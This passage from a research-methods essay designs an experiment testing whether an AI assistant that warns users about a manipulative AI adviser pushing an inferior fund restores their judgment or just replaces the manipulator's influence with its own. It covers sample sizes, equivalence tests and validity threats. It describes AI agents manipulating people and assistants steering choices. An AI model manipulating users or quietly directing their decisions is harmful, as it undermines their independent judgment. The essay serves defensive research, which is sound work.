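retraction effect = P(choose Y without the retraction) − P(choose Y after the retraction)

In world 2 of the fund example, the assistant favoured Y and 60 percent of users bought it. If 59 percent choose Y after the unrelated message and 35 percent after the retraction, the retraction has an effect of 24 points, so at least 24 users in 100 favoured Y only while they trusted the assistant's preference. In world 1, where users judged for themselves, the retraction should make almost no difference.

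The retraction can be truthful. If researchers chose at random which fund the assistant would favour, they can tell participants so, and the test becomes part of the debriefing. They should retract only the assistant's preference and leave the warning about the attacker in place. Telling a participant that the attacker was honest would be false and could send her back to fund X.

A large retraction effect shows only that users' choices depended on what the assistant told them. It does not mean that they were foolish, since users who deferred sensibly should change their minds too.

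A small effect is harder to interpret, because a retracted preference, like a corrected false claim, may keep influencing people. Rani and colleagues review research suggesting that corrections work better when they offer an alternative to the false explanation. A user told to disregard the preference for Y gets no such alternative, so she may keep Y because she has no other view to return to. She may also just want to appear consistent.

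### Giving users new evidence against the assistant's view

New evidence can help distinguish a user who has her own reasons from one who is merely attached to the assistant's conclusion. After the conversation, the researcher might give every user an updated fact sheet showing that Y's annual fees have doubled. Users rate all three funds before and after reading the sheet. The assistant should be absent because it could explain the change away.

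The measure needs a comparison, because some people change their minds more readily than others. If researchers randomly assigned some users an assistant that favoured Y and others one that favoured Z, they can compare how far the average rating of Y falls in each group. Similar falls would suggest that both groups are responding to the fees. A much smaller fall among users whose assistant favoured Y would suggest that the assistant's view is weakening their response to the evidence. The comparison should include all users, not only those who bought Y, because the assistant influenced who bought it.

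A smaller fall in ratings could be reasonable if the assistant had given users good reasons for choosing Y that higher fees do not affect, such as its steady returns. The test therefore works best when the assistant stated a preference without adding facts. Some users should also receive good news about Y, to check that their ratings can move in both directions, although users who started near the top of the scale have little room to move up.

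The two tests are more informative together. A user with her own reasons should keep her choice after the retraction but reconsider when the fees double. A user who sensibly deferred to the assistant should reconsider in both cases. A user who ignores both the retraction and the fees has probably adopted the assistant's conclusion as her own without any reasons that new facts could change. If researchers used only the retraction test, they would mistake her for an independent thinker. Taking one test could affect a user's answers on the other, so researchers should give the tests to separate random groups and compare averages.

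### Relying on a tool without learning its skill

One objection to testing users without the assistant is that most tools don't teach the skills they replace. A smoke alarm doesn't make its owner better at smelling smoke, and nobody concludes that it has taken over her judgment. If an assistant is always available and good at spotting manipulators, a user may reasonably leave that job to it and spend her effort on choosing a fund. She would fail the test with new advisers, but her choice of fund could still be entirely her own.

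So a failure to learn does not prove influence substitution. Spotting manipulators and choosing a fund are separate tasks, and substitution concerns the second. Stronger evidence would be users who do no better alone and also buy whichever fund the assistant favours. Substitution can also occur when a user does learn. She might learn to recognise every tactic the assistant named, resist the next attacker by herself, and still have bought Y in the first conversation because the assistant favoured it.

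Even when relying on the assistant is sensible, how much it harms users depends on how they do without it. Users who do as well alone as people who never had the assistant have lost only the chance to learn. Rani and colleagues suspect that they do worse, which would make every conversation the assistant doesn't monitor more dangerous than before. A manipulator who knows this would have a reason to move the conversation to a phone call, a meeting in person or an app where the assistant doesn't run.

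## A complete study design, with sample sizes

Distinguishing restored judgment from influence substitution and general distrust requires several comparisons, but one experiment can include them all. The design proposed below uses the three-fund task and adds the groups that recent studies lacked.

### Eight groups and a baseline

Fund X is somewhat worse than funds Y and Z, which are about equally good. Y has lower fees, and Z has steadier returns. Half of the users talk to an attacker that pushes X, and the other half talk to a benign agent that answers questions about all three funds and recommends none. Each user also gets one of four kinds of help. The table shows how many users each group needs.

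| Conversation partner | No assistant | Alert only | Alert, recommends Y | Alert, recommends Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 392 | 392 | 784 | 784 |
| Benign agent | 392 | 392 | 784 | 784 |

Another 392 users talk to nobody. They spend the same amount of time on an unrelated puzzle and provide the attacker-free baseline.

The alert has the same wording in every condition, and assistants that make a recommendation add one sentence that names a fund but gives no new facts. Users with a benign agent also get the alert, though for them it is a false alarm. This keeps the assistant's messages identical with and without an attack, and lets researchers see whether a mistaken alert makes people distrust an honest adviser. To measure that distrust, both agents mention two true facts that are not on the fact sheet, such as how long a withdrawal takes, and users later rate whether they believe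 those facts.

The design has no group that gets a recommendation without an alert, so it can't show whether the alert itself makes people more willing to follow the recommendation. Testing that under attack would take two more groups.

### From the first judgment to the delayed test

1. Users read the fact sheet, answer questions that check whether they understood it, rate each fund from 0 to 100 and make a provisional choice.
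2. Software assigns them to groups at random. It does this separately for people who provisionally chose X, Y and Z, so that every group starts with nearly the same mix.
3. They talk to the attacker or the benign agent for ten turns. The assistant sends its message after the agent's third reply and repeats it after the seventh.
4. They make their final choice.
5. They explain the choice in an empty text box. Only then do they rate the two true facts and their trust in the agent and the assistant.
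6. A random half finish that day. They take either the retraction test or the test with new evidence about fees, and then researchers tell them everything about the study.
7. The other half return a week later and, without the assistant, deal with honest and manipulative advisers on a different subject.

Users should have something at stake, such as a bonus that depends on the chosen fund's simulated returns. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, whose participants planned an imaginary trip, suggest that people might have examined the advice more carefully if they had been spending their own money. Researchers can pay everyone the full bonus after the study, so that nobody loses money to the attacker.

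### One outcome and one contrast

The primary outcome is whether a user's final choice is fund Y. The primary contrast measures the substitution effect among attacked users by comparing those whose assistants recommend Y with those whose assistants recommend Z.

Researchers should commit to this contrast before collecting data. Nine groups allow 36 pairwise comparisons, and about two would look significant by chance even if nothing in the experiment had an effect.

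Researchers should also state that the primary contrast includes only attacked users. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, ask researchers to specify whether they want a treatment's effect with or without the other treatment. They could not find a published trial that did this well, so they adapted two reports as examples. Including users who met the benign agent would double the sample for the primary contrast, but the result would average two situations in which people may defer to different degrees.

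### How many people the design needs

*Power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 80 percent power and a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the number of people per group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who choose Y in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The product p(1 − p) measures how much chance affects a share, and it is largest, at 0.25, when the share is one half. Assuming shares near one half is therefore the cautious choice. To detect a difference of 10 points:

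n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.10² = 392

The two groups together need 784 people. By the same formula, about 18 people per group would be enough to detect the larger, 42-point substitution effect of world 2.

An interaction needs more people because it combines four uncertain shares. The most useful one here is the substitution effect under attack minus the substitution effect with a benign agent, which shows whether an attack makes people lean on the assistant more. To detect an interaction of 10 points:

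n = 7.84 × (4 × 0.25) ÷ 0.10² = 784

With four groups, that makes 3,136 people, four times as many as for the simple difference. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health*, a review of trial designs, gives the same ratio as typical of factorial trials that test interactions. Detecting an interaction of 5 points would take 12,544 people, another fourfold increase. Kahan and colleagues report that many trials set up to study interactions recruit too few people to do so.

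The full design needs 5,096 users to finish, so researchers must recruit more to allow for dropouts. One trial cited by Kahan and colleagues needed 550 patients and raised its target to 688 because the researchers expected to lose 20 percent. A single online session should lose fewer, and a 5 percent allowance brings the total to about 5,365. Smith and colleagues paid $14 an hour for a half-hour study, or $7 per person. At that rate, the first session would cost about $38,000 before the recruitment platform's fees.

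Recent studies were much smaller. The table shows roughly the smallest effect each could detect in a single yes-or-no choice with 80 percent power. None measured an interaction of this kind, so the last column assumes four groups of the same size.

| Study | People in total | People per group | Smallest detectable difference | Smallest detectable interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues, one scenario | 120 | about 30 | 36 points | 51 points |
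| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 150 | 30 | 36 points | 51 points |
| Smith and colleagues | 488 | about 244 | 13 points | 18 points |
| Proposed design, recommending assistants | 5,096 | 784 | 7 points | 10 points |

A study can be large enough to show that a protector works but far too small to show how, so these figures are not a criticism of what the studies set out to do. Smith and colleagues calculated that they needed about 260 people and recruited 500. Their outcome was a belief rating, which carries more information than a yes-or-no choice. They could have detected a difference of about 6 points on the 100-point scale, and they found one of 12. Poonsiriwong and colleagues averaged ten choices per person, so they could detect a difference of about 14 percentage points in how often people went along with the chatbot.

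Researchers who can't afford 5,000 participants could run only the two attacked groups whose assistants recommend different funds. About 860 people, less than twice the DISARM sample, would be enough to measure the substitution effect and test whether it is negligible. This smaller study would not test honest conversations or measure the effect of an alert alone.

### What repeated measurements change

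Asking each person for several decisions reduces the number of people needed, but the saving depends on the comparison. If each user made two decisions with the same kind of assistant, the second would add less information than a decision from a new person, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. With a correlation of *r* between the two decisions, the number of people needed per group falls from 392 to 392 × (1 + *r*) ÷ 2, which is 255 when *r* is 0.3.

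The saving is larger when researchers compare each person with herself. Suppose every user met an attacker in one task and a benign agent in another, with an assistant that recommended the same kind of option in both. Her general tendency to follow advice would cancel out. Detecting the 10-point interaction would require 1,568 × (1 − *r*) people in total, where *r* is the correlation between a person's outcomes in the two tasks. With a correlation of 0.3, that is about 1,100 people instead of 3,136.

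A warning in the first conversation can make people suspicious in the second, as may have happened in the warden study. The proposed design therefore gives each user one conversation and repeats only the judgment about the funds. Adjusting the final choices for the provisional ones multiplies the required sample size by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between them. If *r* is 0.5, 588 people per group would give the same statistical power as 784. The correlation won't be known before the pilot, so it is safer to treat the gain as a reserve than to recruit fewer people.

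### Why a non-significant effect does not show independence

Suppose a study with 60 people per group finds a substitution effect of 5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −13 to 23 points. The effect is not significant, but this does not show that users decided independently of the assistant. The data are also compatible with an assistant that decides what nearly a quarter of its users buy.

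Reading a non-significant result as showing no effect is a common mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a more recent article, says the mistake persists despite repeated warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues avoid it by concluding from their non-significant results on flagging only that there was no large effect.

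An *equivalence test* tries to show that an effect is too small to matter, whereas a standard test tries to show that an effect exists. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest effect they would care about. They then run two tests, one to reject effects at or above the positive margin and one to reject effects at or below the negative margin. Both tests reject at the 5 percent level when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between those two limits.

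With 784 people per group, an observed effect of 2 points has a 90 percent interval from about −2 to 6. This is within the 10-point margin, so researchers could conclude that any substitution effect is smaller than 10 points. In the study with 60 people per group, the interval would run from −10 to 20, which extends past the margin, so the result would be undetermined. An effect can also be both statistically significant and negligible, as an observed effect of 5.5 points would be with 784 people per group.

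For 80 percent power with a 10-point margin, the calculation is similar to the earlier one:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.5 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 429

Lakens also gives 429 people per group for a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, which equals 10 points when shares are near one half. A 5-point margin would take 1,713 per group. Both figures assume that the true effect is exactly zero. If it is 2 points, as in world 1, 429 people per group give only about 73 percent power for the 10-point margin, while 784 give more than 90 percent.

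Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the data, since otherwise they could always choose one wide enough for the study to succeed. The ten-point margin is a judgment about what matters, and a regulator might reasonably want 5 points. Opposite reactions by different users can still cancel out.

### From results to conclusions

The table applies only if the attack raised purchases of X well above the baseline and the assistant then lowered them. Otherwise, there is no successful defence to explain.

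| Substitution effect under attack | Other results | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of zero | All three funds near their baseline shares, true facts believed as often as without the assistant | Restored judgment |
| Significant and not within the margin | Effect accounts for at least half of the resisters, true facts believed as often | Influence substitution |
| Within 10 points of zero | True facts believed less often, honest advice rejected more often in the delayed test | General suspicion |
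| Significant and not within the margin | Effect accounts for fewer than half of the resisters, or true facts believed less often | Mixture |
| Neither significant nor within the margin | Any | Undecided |

"Near" and "as often" need margins of their own, for the reasons just given. The dividing line at half of the resisters is a convention. Because the substitution effect is a minimum, some results in the mixture row could be almost complete substitution. Some results will fit none of the rows, such as a negligible substitution effect with shares far from the baseline. The conclusion should then be that the assistant changed people's choices in a way that its recommendation doesn't explain.

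Most likely, the assistant will restore some users' judgment and replace others'. If the substitution effect is 15 points and 75 users in 100 resist, at least a fifth of the resisters followed the assistant, and the rest could have resisted for any reason. In that case, if purchases in the groups that got only the alert are close to the baseline, designers can keep the alert and drop the recommendation.

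Users' written reasons can support a conclusion, but the table omits them because this design does not randomize the assistant's frame and so can't measure frame uptake.

### Threats to the results

**Guessing the purpose.** A message about manipulation tells users what the study is about. Some may follow the assistant because they think the researchers want them to, which would inflate the substitution effect. Wachowiak and colleagues mixed in benign agents to make the purpose harder to guess, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues added choices that had nothing to do with manipulation. The proposed design's false alarms also help, because they mean an alert doesn't prove the adviser is dishonest. Researchers can ask users at the end what they thought the study was testing, but they should not drop those who guessed correctly. The assistant may have affected who guessed, so dropping them would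 cause the same problem as comparing only resisters.

**Ceiling effects.** If 90 percent of users already choose Y, a recommendation can't add much. This limit can also create an interaction that means very little. If the recommendation multiplies the odds of choosing Y by 2.33 in every group, it raises a share of 50 percent to 70 but a share of 80 percent to only 90. The influence is equally strong in both groups, but there appears to be an interaction of 10 points. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial on sample sizes, therefore recommends against interpreting an interaction that is smaller than both main effects. A pilot should confirm that Y and Z each attract a moderate share of users in every group.

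**Unequal dropout.** If people who find the assistant annoying drop out, those who stay will look more compliant than the whole group. Suppose 50 percent of those who finish choose Y when the assistant recommends it and 38 percent when it recommends Z, an effect of 12 points. If 5 percent of each group dropped out, the effect could be as low as 6.4 points, assuming every dropout would have chosen against the recommendation. With 10 percent dropout, it could be as low as 0.8 points. Researchers should report these limits along with the number who left each group.

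Exclusions can have the same effect. Smith and colleagues removed some entries because participants interacted inappropriately with the chatbot, and people who have just learned that a chatbot is manipulating them may be more likely to insult it. They removed only 12 of 500 entries in total, so this can hardly have changed their result.

Smith and colleagues instructed their attacker to back off when a participant resisted and to stop using any tactic after three uses. If DISARM made people resist earlier, they may also have faced less manipulation afterwards, and part of its 12-point benefit would come from the attacker backing off. A real manipulator might press harder instead. Poonsiriwong and colleagues fixed the turns at which manipulation occurred and let the model choose the words. Two coders each found manipulation in 45 of 51 sampled turns that were supposed to contain it, so exposure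 was fairly even. The proposed design should do the same, but researchers should still count the manipulative messages in each group, since users' replies can change how the model carries out its instructions.

**Debriefing.** Researchers owe participants the truth, but telling them too early would spoil the delayed test. In the DISARM study, trust in AI assistants in general was lower after the debriefing than before the study, with or without the disclosures. If everyone learned about the manipulation on the first day, all groups might reject honest advice a week later, and the differences between them would shrink. Only half of the users therefore get the full explanation on the first day. Researchers should tell the others straight away not to use anything they heard for real investments, and send the full explanation to anyone who doesn't return. Wachowiak and colleagues let participants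 withdraw their data after the debriefing. People who feel foolish about buying X may be the most likely to withdraw, so researchers should report withdrawals for each group, along with other dropouts.

### Why language models can't replace the participants

Simulated users are much cheaper. Wachowiak and colleagues ran 16,212 simulated conversations and spent $1,050 on model access, about a third of it on preliminary tests and side experiments. For that price, a researcher could fill all nine groups several times.

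But their comparison of simulated and human users in the same four scenarios is evidence against it. Without the warden, the models were harder to manipulate than people, although the attacker succeeded about as often with both in the hiring, board pitch and investment scenarios. Models and people differed more in how closely they followed the warden under attack, which was similar only in the investment scenario.

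A test of influence substitution measures how readily users follow the assistant, so this difference between simulated users and people matters most here. Models that follow almost every message would produce a large substitution effect even if people would have made up their own minds. The same tendency may explain part of the 23-point drop in attacker success when simulated wardens sent full messages instead of fixed warnings. The investment result is a little more encouraging for a study about funds, but it covers only one scenario, and similar rates of attacker success don't show that people and models chose the same fund when the attacker failed.

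Wachowiak and colleagues recommend their simulations for comparing versions of a warden and stress-testing them, not for estimating how susceptible people are. Researchers could therefore use them here to find an attacker that reliably pushes X and to check that the assistant keeps to its assigned message before any participant sees it.
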